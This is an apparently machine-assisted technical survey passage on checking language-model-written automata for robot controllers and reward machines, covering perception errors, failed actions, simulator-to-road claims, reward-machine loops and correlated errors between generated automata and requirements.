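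*Towards Reliable and Robust LLM Planning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses symbolic feedback to have a language model refine its plans over several rounds. *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (2026) introduces a verifier that returns the cause of a failure to the planner, whereas earlier verifiers only rejected the plan. Both approaches keep the information that DPO-AF reduces to a count. A direct comparison would give a current model the same failed automata, once as explanations in the prompt and once as training data. It would also include a model that has not been fine-tuned but is given one good example, and a controller that does nothing.

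## Running a checked automaton on a robot

A controller that comes out of a repair loop or a fine-tuned model has so far read its propositions from the labels of an environment model, which are correct by definition. A robot has to get them from a camera or another sensor, and its actions have to move something. Each step then has four parts:

1. The robot takes an image, and a vision model decides which propositions are true.
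2. The automaton takes a transition whose condition matches these readings, and outputs an action.
3. Lower-level software turns the action into motor commands.
4. The world changes, partly because of the action, and the robot takes another image.

The model checker covers only the second part. Suppose a robot takes the pedestrian's place, and a new proposition, *read green*, is true when the vision model reports a green light. The repaired controller crosses only when *read green* is true, so it satisfies □(*cross* → *read green*) however bad the camera is. But the requirement was □(*cross* → *green*), which the controller violates if the environment model lets *green* and *read green* vary independently. The counterexample is a robot crossing at a red light that the vision model reported as green.

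### A third value for propositions

*Multimodal Pretrained Models for Sequential Decision-Making* (Yang, Neary and Topcu, 2023) handles unreliable readings by letting the robot wait. Its method, Automata2Env, uses Grounded-SAM, a vision model that searches an image for whatever a text describes and gives each detection a confidence score. If it finds nothing, the score is zero. Two thresholds turn the score into a reading. In the 2024 version, a proposition is true if the score is above 0.45, false if it is below 0.2, and *uncertain* in between. For uncertain readings, the controller gets an extra transition that leads back to the same state and outputs no action.

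In the road-crossing demonstration, Grounded-SAM misidentified a red light as green with a score of 0.4. The score fell between the thresholds, so the controller stayed where it was. With a single threshold below 0.4, the controller could have crossed on red.

The second demonstration is a robot arm that has to remove the red blocks from a table and leave the yellow ones, while somebody may add more blocks at any time. GPT-4's steps are to target a block, classify its colour, place it off the table if it is red, and start again. In the 2023 version, Yang and colleagues also varied the upper threshold:

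| Threshold for "true" | Score for "red" | What the arm did |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.45 | waited, because the colour was uncertain |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | placed the block off the table |
| 0.35 | 0.38 | placed the block off the table, although it was yellow |

The rule is that the arm never removes a yellow block. The paper writes it as ¬*place* ∧ *yellow*, which would require a yellow block and forbid placing anything. The intended formula must be □¬(*place* ∧ *yellow*). The controller passes the check against this formula, but the arm in the last row still violated it because the vision model was wrong about the colour.

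### From accuracy to a probability

To put a number on this risk, Yang and colleagues ran Grounded-SAM on Argoverse, a set of driving images with known contents. With the 2024 thresholds, 98.3% of the "true" readings and 97.5% of the "false" ones were correct. They then check a weaker statement than the requirement Φ itself, namely that Φ holds if every certain reading is correct. If the controller passes, a run with N certain readings satisfies Φ with a probability of at least

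min(0.983, 0.975)ᴺ = 0.975ᴺ.

The road-crossing demonstration had five certain readings, which gives 88.1%. One round with the robot arm had three, which gives 92.7%.

A longer example makes it easier to see what the formula counts. Suppose a robot may cross only if the light is green and no car is coming, and it takes four images at the kerb:

| Image | *green* | *car* | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
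| 1 | false | true | wait |
| 2 | false | false | wait |
| 3 | uncertain | false | wait |
| 4 | true | false | cross |

Seven of the eight readings are certain, so the bound is 0.975⁷, or 83.8%. Multiplying assumes that errors are independent, or at least that a correct reading doesn't make the next one more likely to be wrong. Without that assumption, subtracting the seven error probabilities from 1 gives a bound of 1 − 7 × 0.025, or 82.5%. The assumption therefore makes little difference in a short run but a large difference in a long one. After 60 readings, multiplying still gives 22%, while subtracting gives a number below zero, which guarantees nothing.

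The bound is also pessimistic, since an error in the first image that makes the robot wait cannot break the requirement. But the robot keeps looking until it reads "green", so every look at a red light is another chance to make a mistake. If the vision model misreads red as green in 1% of images and the robot looks once a second during a one-minute red phase, it will cross on red with a probability of 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or 45%, assuming independent errors. Counting only the two readings on which the robot crosses would give 0.983 × 0.975, or 95.8%, which still means about four unsafe decisions in a hundred crossings. That calculation is wrong because it assumes that the robot crosses on a randomly chosen image.

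In practice, readings from consecutive images of the same light share many errors, because low sun can make a red lamp look green for a while. This lowers the 45%. It also makes requiring two "green" readings in a row less effective. If errors were independent, this requirement would cut the error rate from 1% to 0.01% per pair, but if the second reading has the same error as the first, the rate stays at 1%.

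The more serious problem is that Yang and colleagues apply the 97.5% to the robot by assuming that its images have the same distribution as the validation images. This is debatable for a pedestrian crossing, since Argoverse consists of driving scenes. It is false for the robot arm, because the paper applies the accuracy measured on cars, crosswalks and traffic lights to coloured blocks on a table. The 92.7% is therefore unsupported, even if independence holds. The true figure could be higher, since blocks are simple objects, but finding out would require testing on images of blocks.

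Propositions about movement are even harder to evaluate. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that object detectors handle static scenes well but miss motion. A single image can show a car but not whether it is approaching or parked, and the road-crossing rules from the earlier papers depend on that difference.

### When waiting is the wrong action

The extra transition protects requirements such as "never cross on red", but it can keep the robot from ever crossing. If the scores always fall between the thresholds, no certain reading is ever wrong, so the assumption behind the probability holds. But the robot waits at the kerb forever, and the requirement □◇*green* → ◇*cross* fails. To guarantee that requirement, the designer has to assume that the camera gives a certain reading of the green light often enough, which the accuracy figures don't show.

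Waiting can also be dangerous. The right-turn controller discussed earlier drives forward on green before it checks for cars from the left, so an uncertain reading could leave it stopped in the junction. The effect of "no action" also depends on the robot. An arm that receives no new command will usually hold still, but a vehicle may continue at its last speed while its controller waits for a reliable reading.

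Some requirements rule out waiting. One rule in *RepV* requires a four-legged robot indoors to bypass obstacles without stopping. A robot that pauses whenever it is unsure whether there is an obstacle would violate this rule. Designers who add an uncertain reading therefore have to recheck the modified controller against every requirement, including those about progress.

In *Know Where You're Uncertain When Planning with Multimodal Foundation Models* (Bhatt, Yang and colleagues, 2024), the robot instead looks again when an image scores below 0.7. It turns its camera, switches to another camera or takes a new picture after a short delay. A different angle can remove a shadow or an obstruction that would remain in another picture from the same spot. On 50 real driving scenes, the average score rose from 0.842 to 0.936. Some of this rise is automatic, though, because the procedure replaces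 the lowest-scoring images.

The score comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses labelled examples to turn a model's confidence into an error rate. Bhatt and colleagues present the score as a lower bound on the probability that the reading is correct. Like the Argoverse figure, it requires new images to come from the same distribution as the labelled ones, and even then it can be wrong for a particular image. Suppose half of all images are clear, with confidences of 0.99 and 0.01 for two possible objects, and the vision model is always right about them. The other half are murky, with confidences of 0.51 and 0.49, and the model is right half the time. Their formula calculates the share of labelled examples in which the correct object's confidence was higher than the second-highest confidence in the new image. For a murky image, this includes all the clear examples and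 half the murky ones, giving a score of 0.75. That is above the threshold, so the robot would accept the image even though the reading has only a 0.5 probability of being correct. The method's guarantee holds on average over all images for an error rate chosen in advance, but the formula sets the rate using the new image's confidences.

Bhatt and colleagues compute a second score for each plan and execute only plans that score at least 0.7. Four of the 50 plans from their fine-tuned model violated a requirement, and all four scored below the threshold, so filtering reduced the violation rate from 8% to zero. This is encouraging, but with at most 46 accepted plans, a true violation rate of about 6% could still produce no violations. The number of good plans the threshold rejected would matter just as much, because rejecting them keeps the robot from completing tasks.

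### When an action fails

Automata2Env deals only with misreadings, but the check also assumes that every action succeeds. The harm from a failed action depends on whether the controller observes the result.

If a red block slips out of the robot arm's gripper and stays on the table, the arm's controller returns to its first step, finds a block and tries again. The road-crossing controller from LLM2Automata is less flexible, but it won't start crossing from the wrong place, because GPT-4 made being at the crossing a precondition for *cross road*. If the robot's wheels spin on the way there, it waits where it got stuck, possibly forever. A GLM2FSA controller has no such precondition and would go on to the next step as if the robot had arrived.

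Designers can include failures in the check by adding transitions to the environment model in which the robot performs an action and nothing happens. A requirement such as "the table eventually has no red blocks" then fails, with a counterexample in which the gripper slips every time. To pass, it needs a further assumption, such as that an action the robot keeps trying will succeed again and again, just as an earlier requirement needed the assumption that the light keeps turning green. Meng and colleagues point out that once an assumption breaks while the robot is running, the robot's controller is no longer guaranteed to be correct.

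The third part of the step, translating an action into a motor command, can also fail by producing a command that does something else. In a demonstration on a computer, Yang and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the terminal command for each action in restoring a folder from the trash. The checked automaton contains an action for restoring the folder, the computer runs a command that moves a file, and the check does not establish that the command carries out the action.

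### Recorded runs and all runs

Simulators let engineers test what the environment model leaves out, such as the time a car needs to slow down. In the Carla runs mentioned earlier, Yang and colleagues recorded which propositions were true and which actions each controller chose, then calculated what share of the recordings satisfied each of five driving requirements.

A model checker rejects a controller if any run violates a requirement, however rare that run is, whereas the share of recordings that satisfy the requirement depends on how often the simulator produces such a run. Suppose a car arrives from the left at the wrong moment in one of 500 right turns. The controller with the outdated check fails requirement 5 in the model checker, but satisfies it in 99.8% of recordings and has an 82% chance of completing a hundred runs without a violation. The share can help an engineer decide which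 fault to repair first, which the model checker's result cannot, but it is weak evidence that a controller has no fault. Even 300 runs without a violation are compatible with a true violation rate of 1%.

Two of the five requirements say that the car eventually stops, so their shares also depend on when the recording ends.

Yang and colleagues call the two kinds of evaluation consistent because the number of requirements satisfied in the check and the shares in Carla both rose after fine-tuning. Both could rise even if the two methods disagreed about many individual controllers. It would be more informative to compare the results for each controller, and especially to look for one that passes the check for a safety requirement but violates it in a recording. One such recording would prove that something in the check was wrong, perhaps because the environment model lacked a transition or an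 action took longer than one step.

It would probably not point to a misreading, however, because the propositions in these runs came from the Carla simulator's own data, which include the position of every car. The recordings therefore test the controller's decisions with nearly perfect perception.

### From the simulator to the road

Yang and colleagues nevertheless argue that their controllers can move directly to real cars "with the same degree of formal guarantee". They reason that the controller bases its decisions only on what the car observes, so if a vision model is about equally accurate in the simulator and in reality, the controller behaves consistently in both. A controller that meets the requirements in the simulator would therefore also meet them in reality.

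To show that the detector is equally accurate on simulated and real images, they ran Grounded-SAM on images from Carla and on real driving photographs from NuImages, then grouped the detections by confidence score. Accuracy at each confidence level was about the same for both sets. This is a better comparison than a single average, and it is good evidence that Carla's images are realistic enough for this detector. The second step of the argument requires much more evidence.

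Accuracy counts false detections and missed detections equally. Suppose 100 of 1,000 images show a car coming from the left. A vision model that detects all 100 cars but also reports a car in 50 of the other images is 95% accurate, and so is one that reports no false cars but misses 50 real ones. The false detections make the controller wait unnecessarily, which is less dangerous than turning in front of traffic because the model missed a car.

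Equal rates for each kind of error would not be enough either, because the timing of the errors also matters. Suppose the vision model misses a car in 5% of the images that contain one, both in the simulator and on the road, and each car is in view for ten images. If the misses are scattered at random, 40% of cars go unnoticed in at least one image, and the controller can start its turn after a single reading that the road is clear. If the model instead misses 5% of cars in every image, say because of their colour, only those cars are at risk. The rate of dangerous turns could differ eightfold between two settings even though the vision model is equally accurate in both.

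The first step of the argument also has a gap. The car's decisions depend on its observations, which depend on where its earlier actions have taken it. A car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 14 metres to stop at a friction coefficient of 0.7, and about 25 metres at 0.4, which is more like a wet road. Even though the controller outputs *stop* at the same moment in both cases, the car ends up about 11 metres further on when the road is wet. It may then be past the stop line, where its camera has a different view and its next decision may differ. Real drivers may also behave differently from simulated ones.

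The Carla recordings may also have taken their propositions from the simulator rather than the vision model. If so, the vision model's accuracy in Carla cannot explain why the controllers did well there, and moving to a real car would replace near-perfect readings with imperfect ones.

Justifying a transfer from the simulator to the road would require evidence that whole sequences of true conditions, readings and action effects unfold in the same way in both. Even then, the evidence would show only that the controller fails about as often on the road as in the simulator, which is a valuable statistical estimate but not a formal guarantee.

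Bhatt and colleagues make a similar claim on different grounds. They fine-tuned a vision-language model only on Carla images, and its plans for the 50 real scenes satisfied the requirements with a probability of 95.9%, compared with 31.6% for the untuned model. So the training did carry over to real photographs. But they check each plan as a straight chain of steps whose first state contains the objects in the photograph. The chain doesn't include the light changing or another car arriving, so a plan with an outdated check could pass.

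### Checked plans on real robots

Few published robot runs have used plans that a language model wrote and a model checker approved. In their 2024 paper on robot programs, Yang and colleagues ran both right-turn programs on the outdoor Jackal. Only the program that had failed the check drove on with a pedestrian in view. The indoor Jackal fetched the backpack with its verified program, and the outdoor robot completed a longer drive made up of verified parts. They report only checks for Spot, the robot dog. The few successful runs confirm that the programs work on real hardware, but they don't establish a failure rate.

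*RepV* (2025) covers more kinds of machine: a Jackal, a four-legged Unitree Go2 and a small drone. The learned checker approved each plan with an estimated probability above 90%. The drone flew a square in light wind and kept within its limits, which were to stay below ten metres and land at no more than one metre per second. Landing speed depends on the wind and the flight software as much as on the plan, so neither a learned checker nor a model checker could have determined it from the program text alone. The model checker took less than 0.1 seconds per plan and the learned checker took 2.5 seconds, so where a formula exists, a robot could run the model checker on every new plan before moving.

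Work on behaviour trees, which organise a robot's actions in a branching structure instead of a list of states, has gone further in linking verification to execution on the robot. *A formal implementation of Behavior Trees to act in robotics* (2025) uses one formal model both for model checking and for running the robot, with links to its real actions and perceptions. This removes the risk, seen in the NuSMV listings earlier, that the robot runs something different from what was checked. *BehaVerify* (2026) is a verification tool for behaviour trees. Neither work covers trees written by a language model, though there is no obvious obstacle to applying them to such trees.

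The most useful idea for measuring how checked automata perform on a robot comes from *Verify2Act* (2026), which has no model checker. It uses a learned model of the world to choose between plans for a small robot arm that stacks and sorts blocks. Its evaluation counts the runs that reached the goal and, separately, the plans that would have reached it if every movement had succeeded. The difference is the number of failures due to execution. The same counts would suit checked automata, with a third for misread propositions, which a person could tally from the robot's own video.

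## Checking automata that give reward

A controller chooses the robot's actions, so a model checker can examine what the robot will do. A reward machine only scores the agent's actions. A separate policy, usually a neural network, chooses those actions and learns from the scores. When a language model writes the reward machine, the policy does not exist yet, so there is no behaviour to check.

The model checker can instead combine the reward machine with an environment model in which the agent may take any action. A new proposition, *reward*, is true at every step where the machine gives reward. The *requirement check* tests whether every rewarded run meets the requirement, and the *reachability check* tests whether any rewarded run is possible.

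### Coffee without breakages

The running example in *Reward Machines* (2020) is an office laid out as a grid. The agent has to step on the coffee machine's square and then on the office's square, and it breaks any decoration it steps on. Suppose a language model turns "fetch coffee and take it to the office" into this machine:

- *Start*: if *coffee*, go to *Has coffee*; otherwise stay.
- *Has coffee*: if *office*, pay 1 and go to *Done*; otherwise stay.
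- *Done*: the episode ends.

The requirement is that a run which touches a decoration never earns reward:

□(*decoration* → □¬*pay*).

The machine fails, because it ignores decorations. Leaving out the empty squares in between, the counterexample is:

| Event | State before | Reward | State after |
|---|---|---|---|
| *coffee* | *Start* | 0 | *Has coffee* |
| *decoration* | *Has coffee* | 0 | *Has coffee* |
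| *office* | *Has coffee* | 1 | *Done* |

The repaired machine has a fourth state, *Failed*, where it never gives a reward. It enters *Failed* from *Start* or *Has coffee* as soon as the agent touches a decoration. Both transitions are necessary. If only *Has coffee* led to *Failed*, the agent could touch a decoration on its way to the coffee machine and still earn the reward.

The formula doesn't cover decorations that the agent breaks after it receives the reward. A stricter version, ◇*decoration* → □¬*pay*, would cover them, but no machine that gives the reward on delivery could satisfy it if the run continued, because the machine cannot take the reward back. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* by ending the episode when the agent succeeds or fails beyond recovery.

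Now suppose the language model omits the reward, so that *pay* is never true. The machine passes the requirement check vacuously, but an agent would learn nothing from it. For the reachability check, an engineer gives the model checker the claim □¬*pay*, which should be false. The repaired machine violates the claim, and the counterexample is the intended run, coffee and then office. The machine without the reward satisfies the claim, which exposes the fault.

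The two checks need different environment models. Extra transitions can only cause false alarms in the requirement check, but they can make the reachability check pass wrongly. For example, if a decoration fills the only doorway to the office, no agent can deliver the coffee without breaking the decoration. An environment model that allows events in any order would still produce a run in which the agent gets the coffee and then reaches the office. Replaying that run in the simulator would reveal the mistake.

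If a formula specifies the whole task, you can compute the machine from it and skip the requirement check. *Skill Machines* (2022) describes this for several restricted kinds of LTL. The resulting machine gives a reward of 1 on transitions that complete the task and 0 on all others. The check is useful when the formulas cover only part of the task, as in the driving examples.

### What the policy may still do

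The repaired machine gives no reward for breaking a decoration or for standing still, so an agent that has broken one decoration has no incentive to avoid breaking the others.

Even if only clean runs are rewarded, the policy with the highest expected reward may break decorations. Suppose a clean route takes 12 steps, and a shorter one takes 6 but passes so close to a vase that the agent breaks it in 5% of runs. Reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards, here by 1% per step. The clean route is then worth 0.99¹² = 0.886 and the risky one 0.95 × 0.99⁶ = 0.894, so the best policy takes the risky route. A penalty of 0.2 for breaking the vase would make the clean route better.

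Training also often falls short of the best policy. In *RM-VLM*, Parac, Ardon and colleagues (2026) trained agents on images in several simulated environments. One task was to pick up a red, a blue and a green ball in that order without ever picking up a box. With an expert-written reward machine and correct event labels, the agents succeeded in only 58% of episodes. The agent may have run out of time in some of the failed episodes, so the failure rate does not measure how often agents picked up a box.

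The trained policy therefore needs checking too. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) does this. Given a model of the office that includes the chance of knocking over the vase, a probabilistic model checker such as Storm could calculate the 5% before the agent moves.

### Wrong events

Both checks assume that the machine receives the right events. If the detector misses a decoration, the repaired machine rewards a run in which the agent broke one. If the detector reports coffee where there is none, the agent earns the reward without carrying any coffee.

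Consistent errors are worse than random ones because the agent can learn to exploit them. Suppose the short route now goes straight through the vase. If the detector misses the vase at random, it must miss more than 94% of the time for the short route to be worth more than the clean one. But if the detector never recognises this particular vase, the agent gets more reward by breaking it on every trip.

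Random errors still do a lot of damage, because a reward machine has a memory and one wrong event can leave it in the wrong state for the rest of the episode. Parac, Ardon and colleagues deliberately flipped event labels in a grid world where the agent had to visit a red, a blue and a green object while avoiding triangles:

| Labels flipped | Episodes with a wrong machine state | Success when the machine trusts every label | Success with a belief |
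|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 95% | 94% |
| 0.5% | 11% | 82% | 90% |
| 2% | 37% | 70% | 85% |
| 5% | 64% | 42% | 79% |

The second column applies to a machine that treats every label as correct. The belief in the last column is a set of probabilities, one for each machine state. A program updates them using the detector's error rates and information about which events can occur together. In this grid every object has a colour and a shape, so a report of "red" without a shape is probably a mistake. In a worked example by Parac, Ardon and colleagues, such a report leaves 94% of the probability on the starting state.

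The remaining 6% goes to the state in which the agent has reached a red object. The agent's reward is the change in the expected total, so with a reward of 1 it earns 0.06 for a mistake. Passing the requirement check would therefore no longer guarantee that a bad run earns nothing.

### A second language model as critic

In *ARM-FM*, Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write reward machines, along with a short Python function to detect each event. A second language model, the critic, reviewed each machine and requested changes over several rounds. Its prompt covered missing events, unreachable states, unintended loops and rewards that an agent could exploit. Another prompt covered the Python functions.

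In three long grid-world tasks, agents trained with the machines came close to the maximum reward, while agents trained by other methods made no progress. But a person had to intervene for three of the seven groups of tasks. In one, the machine had no transition for an agent that drops its key. In another, the machine gave too few intermediate rewards. In the third, a set of robot-arm tasks called Meta-World, the rewards led the agent to grasp the object without moving it to its destination.

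Creus Castanyer and colleagues argue that their machines preserve the best policy for the original task, provided that no loop in a machine pays a positive total. They state that all their machines meet this condition, but the printed Meta-World machine does not:

| What the arm does | Transition | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Approaches the object | u₀ to u₁ | +0.20 |
| Grasps it | u₁ to u₂ | +0.40 |
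| Lets go | u₂ to u₀ | −0.40 |

Each round gives a reward of 0.20 and leaves the arm next to the object, so it can start again. Before discounting, fifteen rounds give 3.0, while delivering the object gives 2.9 plus the environment's own reward. The critic may not be responsible for the loop, since a person had rescaled the rewards in this machine. A simple graph search would have found the loop without any environment model.

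The printed machine for Craftium, a game similar to Minecraft, has a different fault. The agent must collect wood, stone, iron and finally a diamond, and the list of rewards has an entry for each. All four entries start from the first state, but only the one for wood matches a transition. As written, the machine gives a reward of 0.25 for wood and nothing for the diamond. The reachability check would still pass because the wood reward is reachable, so engineers who use intermediate rewards should run the check separately for each reward. The trained agent did mine diamonds, so the training code presumably used a correct version.

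Creus Castanyer and colleagues suggest formal verification as future work, to reduce the need for human reviewers.

### Reward trees checked by a solver

Potteiger, Samaddar and colleagues (2026) formally check generated rewards in *Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks using Behavior Trees*. They use a behaviour tree whose leaves are small reward machines. ChatGPT-5 divides the task into subtasks and writes two formulas for each, one for whether the subtask is complete and one for whether the agent is near the object. A leaf gives reward when its formula becomes true and deducts reward when it becomes false again, for example because the agent has dropped a key. The tree also limits the available actions at each stage, so an agent that is still walking to a door can only turn or move forward.

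Z3, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical constraints, then tests the formulas against a symbolic model of the environment:

| Property | What Z3 looks for | Desired result |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | A run that finishes the task although a subtask never counted as complete | None exists |
| Proximity | A run in which a subtask becomes complete although the agent was not near the object one step earlier | None exists |
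| Non-triviality | Several runs in which a given formula is never true | They exist |
| Persistence | Several runs that finish the task, with each subtask staying complete once achieved | They exist |

Persistence resembles the reachability check, because an agent can earn the full reward only on such a run. The printed formula is too weak, since any run that does not finish the task satisfies it. The version checked in Z3 was evidently stricter, because it rejected a formula that would have passed the printed one.

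That formula counted the first subtask as complete when a door was open. When the agent stands in the doorway, it hides the door, and the environment records the door's state as −1. The subtask then no longer counted as complete, so no run could finish the task without losing reward. ChatGPT-5 received Z3's result and added the value −1 to the formula. In a task with a robot arm, Z3 found a run in which a block reached its target before the arm counted as near. ChatGPT-5 fixed this by increasing the distance that counts as near.

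The completion property reverses the implication in the coffee requirement. It ensures that an agent gets reward if it succeeds, but not only if it succeeds. Suppose ChatGPT-5 had defined reaching the goal as being within three squares of it, and being near the goal as being within four. Both formulas could pass all the tests, and the tree would reward an agent that stops three squares away. Potteiger and colleagues also give a separate reward for finishing the task, which limits the harm.

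Z3 checks runs of 25 steps, while training episodes last up to 500. This is bounded model checking, which can miss a violation that takes more than 25 steps to appear. The symbolic model matches the grid worlds exactly but simplifies the robot arm. If Z3 finds no counterexample within 15 minutes, the system treats the formula as correct. The slowest check in the experiments took about eight minutes, so none reached this limit.

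Potteiger and colleagues compared four kinds of reward on five sets of tasks, each with and without random failures such as a dropped key. In the hardest set, agents with the full tree succeeded at least 80% of the time on average, compared with at most 70% for the others. They also transferred agents trained in a grid world to a simulated quadcopter and ran 100 episodes:

| Reward during training | Success without random failures | Success with random failures |
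|---|---|---|
| Whole task only | 0% | 0% |
| Whole task, plus each subtask once | 5% | 57% |
| Tree without limits on actions | 94% | 45% |
| Full tree | 97% | 94% |

Random failures apparently helped in the second row, which suggests that results vary a lot between training runs. More importantly, none of the four versions keeps the tree but leaves out Z3, so the experiments support the tree's design but do not measure how much the checking contributed. Training one agent on ChatGPT-5's original formulas and another on the repaired ones would measure this.

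### Experience and expert machines in place of a model checker

In *Using Large Language Models to Automate and Expedite Reinforcement Learning* (Meshkat Alsadat, Gaglione and colleagues, 2024), counterexamples come from the agent's experience. A language model writes an automaton that should accept every sequence of events that can earn reward. If the agent earns reward on a sequence the automaton rejects, a program adds that sequence to the prompt and the model writes a new automaton. A solver then finds the smallest reward machine that fits both the automaton and the recorded episodes. Training converged about 30% faster in two case studies. This method works only if the environment already gives the right reward, and it cannot find mistakes on runs the agent has never tried.

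Parac, Ardon and colleagues instead compared generated machines with expert-written ones. They had the language model Gemma-4-31B write ten machines for each of twelve tasks, then tested whether each machine accepted the same shortest successful event sequences, up to length 15, as the expert's machine for that task. Of the 120 machines, 114 did, and the other six were malformed, for instance because one event led to two different states. This is a good way to evaluate a language model, but anyone who already has the expert's machine does not need the generated one.

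None of these four systems runs a model checker such as NuSMV on the generated reward machines, though Z3's bounded search is similar. Small tasks would take little computation to check. The coffee example has 108 squares in the version by Parac, Nodari and colleagues, so with the repaired machine's four states it has at most 432 combined states. Writing the environment model would take much more work for Craftium or a robot arm, where the agent's surroundings are not a small grid.

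## What checking finds when one model writes both automaton and requirements

If an automaton passes a check, the automaton, the environment model and the requirement agree with one another, but all three may still differ from what the user meant. When people write the requirements, as they did for the driving controllers discussed earlier, a language model that misreads the task will often produce an automaton that breaks one of them. When the same language model writes both the automaton and the requirements, it can make the same mistake in both, and the model checker will find nothing wrong.

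Suppose parents tell a cleaning robot to "vacuum the nursery when the baby is up". A language model writes three steps (wait until the baby is awake, drive to the nursery, vacuum) and the requirement □(*vacuum* → *awake*). The model checker returns a run in which the baby falls asleep again while the robot is on its way. The language model adds a condition to the last step, and the new controller passes. But the parents used "up" to mean out of bed and out of the room, and the robot now vacuums beside a cot with the baby in it. The check found the timing fault but missed this one because the language model had translated "up" as "awake" in both the controller and the requirement.

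### Who writes which part

Llama 2 wrote only the steps in Yang and colleagues' driving experiments, but other work leaves more to the language model. In the plan-checking study by Ramani and colleagues, GPT-4o or GPT-5 translates the plan, its surroundings and its goal. *UPPAAi* (Dolog, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) connects Anthropic's language model Claude to the model checker Uppaal, so Claude can write models and requirements at a user's request. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) show language models the code of programs and have them write the requirements (*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*). *CEDAR* (Chen, Velasquez and Trivedi, 2026) learns one automaton for a skill and another for a constraint, both from a single language model's answers.

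| Work | Automaton or program | Environment model | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues (driving) | Llama 2's steps, converted by fixed rules | people or system manuals | people |
| Ramani and colleagues | GPT-4o or GPT-5, from a given plan | the same language model | the same language model |
| Dolog and colleagues | Claude, or an existing model | Claude, or an existing model | Claude, at the user's request |
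| Wang and colleagues | human programmers | none | a language model that has read the program |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-5.5's answers, corrected by play | none (the game itself) | GPT-5.5's answers, corrected by a person |

### How many passes are wrong

Suppose, for illustration, that a language model writes 100 automata, of which 20 are wrong, and all 80 correct ones pass. The share of wrong automata among those that pass then depends on how many of the 20 also satisfy the requirements.

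| | Requirements miss a fifth of the errors | A shared source makes them miss three quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Correct automata that pass | 80 | 80 |
| Wrong automata that pass | 4 | 15 |
| All passes | 84 | 95 |
| Share of passes that are wrong | 4.8% | 15.8% |

In general, if a share *e* of the automata is wrong and the requirements miss a share *m* of those, the wrong share among the passes is *em* / (1 − *e* + *em*). With *m* = 1 this is *e*, the same as before checking. The worse requirements give the higher pass rate, 95% instead of 84%, so a developer who judges the system by its pass rate would choose them.

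A repair loop does not change these shares if it replaces each failed automaton with a new one of the same average quality until one passes. All 100 tasks then end with a passing automaton, and about 5 or 16 of those automata are wrong.

Requirements can also be wrong when the automaton is right, which causes false alarms. Suppose the automaton and the requirement are each wrong in 20 of the 100 tasks, and that when both are wrong, they are wrong in the same way, so the check passes. If the mistakes are independent, both are wrong in 4 tasks and exactly one is wrong in 32. That leaves 68 passes, 4 of them wrong (5.9%). If a shared source of error makes both wrong in 15 tasks, exactly one is wrong in only 10, and 15 of the 90 passes are wrong (16.7%). Few false alarms may therefore mean either that the requirements are good or that they repeat the automaton's mistakes.

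### How often separate authors make the same mistake

Engineers treated agreement as evidence of correctness long before language models existed. One argument for writing a critical program twice was that testers could accept any result on which both versions agreed. This assumes that separately written programs fail independently, an assumption Knight and Leveson tested in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

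In Knight and Leveson's experiment, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification to decide from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each program succeeded on more than 99% of a million random tests. But at least two programs failed on 1,255 of the tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if failures were independent. About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, a program can test whether three points lie on a line by checking whether the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180. The specification was clear on this point, so Knight and Leveson blame a poor grasp of geometry. Advocates of the method disputed the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* responds to their objections.

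In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents from several companies, writing in three programming languages. Of the 48 programs that passed the acceptance tests, 27 never failed in a million further tests. On 429 of those tests, two or more of the other programs failed together, compared with an expected 115. The most common mistake was again geometric. Many programs computed the circle through three points when the task asked for the smallest circle containing them. The two circles differ when the points form a triangle with an obtuse angle. Using a different agent or programming language did not prevent this mistake. Still, a majority vote among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

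The most relevant measurement for one model writing both the automaton and the requirements is in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had twelve language models solve 224 programming problems, then calculated how much a majority vote would improve reliability if the programs failed independently. Votes among five programs achieved 44% of that improvement, and votes among programs from the same language model achieved less than 30%.

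Different language models share errors on factual questions too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second, where random guessing would give 33% and 13%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Having a second strong model write the requirements may therefore help less than expected.

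These averages hide large differences between pairs of models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer, as a share of the pairs of answers in which at least one is wrong. This share ranged from 2% to 47% across four pairs of models on difficult science questions. In the last example above, the same measure would be 11% for independent mistakes (4 of 36) and 60% for the shared source (15 of 25).

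All these experiments compare two programs or two answers. An automaton and a requirement are less alike than either pair, so some of their errors should be less likely to match.

### Faults that still show up

A requirement such as "never turn right with a car from the left" describes a single moment, but the controller has to satisfy it over a sequence of steps while the world changes. A language model can write the requirement correctly and still produce a procedure that relies on an outdated check. The model checker will find that fault even though the same language model wrote both, and it will also find a step that plainly contradicts a rule. Dead ends are even easier to find, because the checker can look for states without a successor regardless of what the instruction meant.

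In one such case, Dolog and colleagues gave Claude an existing model of a LEGO machine that sorts red and black boxes on a conveyor belt, and asked whether it sorts them all correctly. Claude turned the question into formal requirements, and Uppaal reported a violation. The machine had one timer for all the black boxes, so a second box could reset it before the first had reached the piston that pushes boxes off the belt. Claude gave each black box its own timer, and the new version passed.

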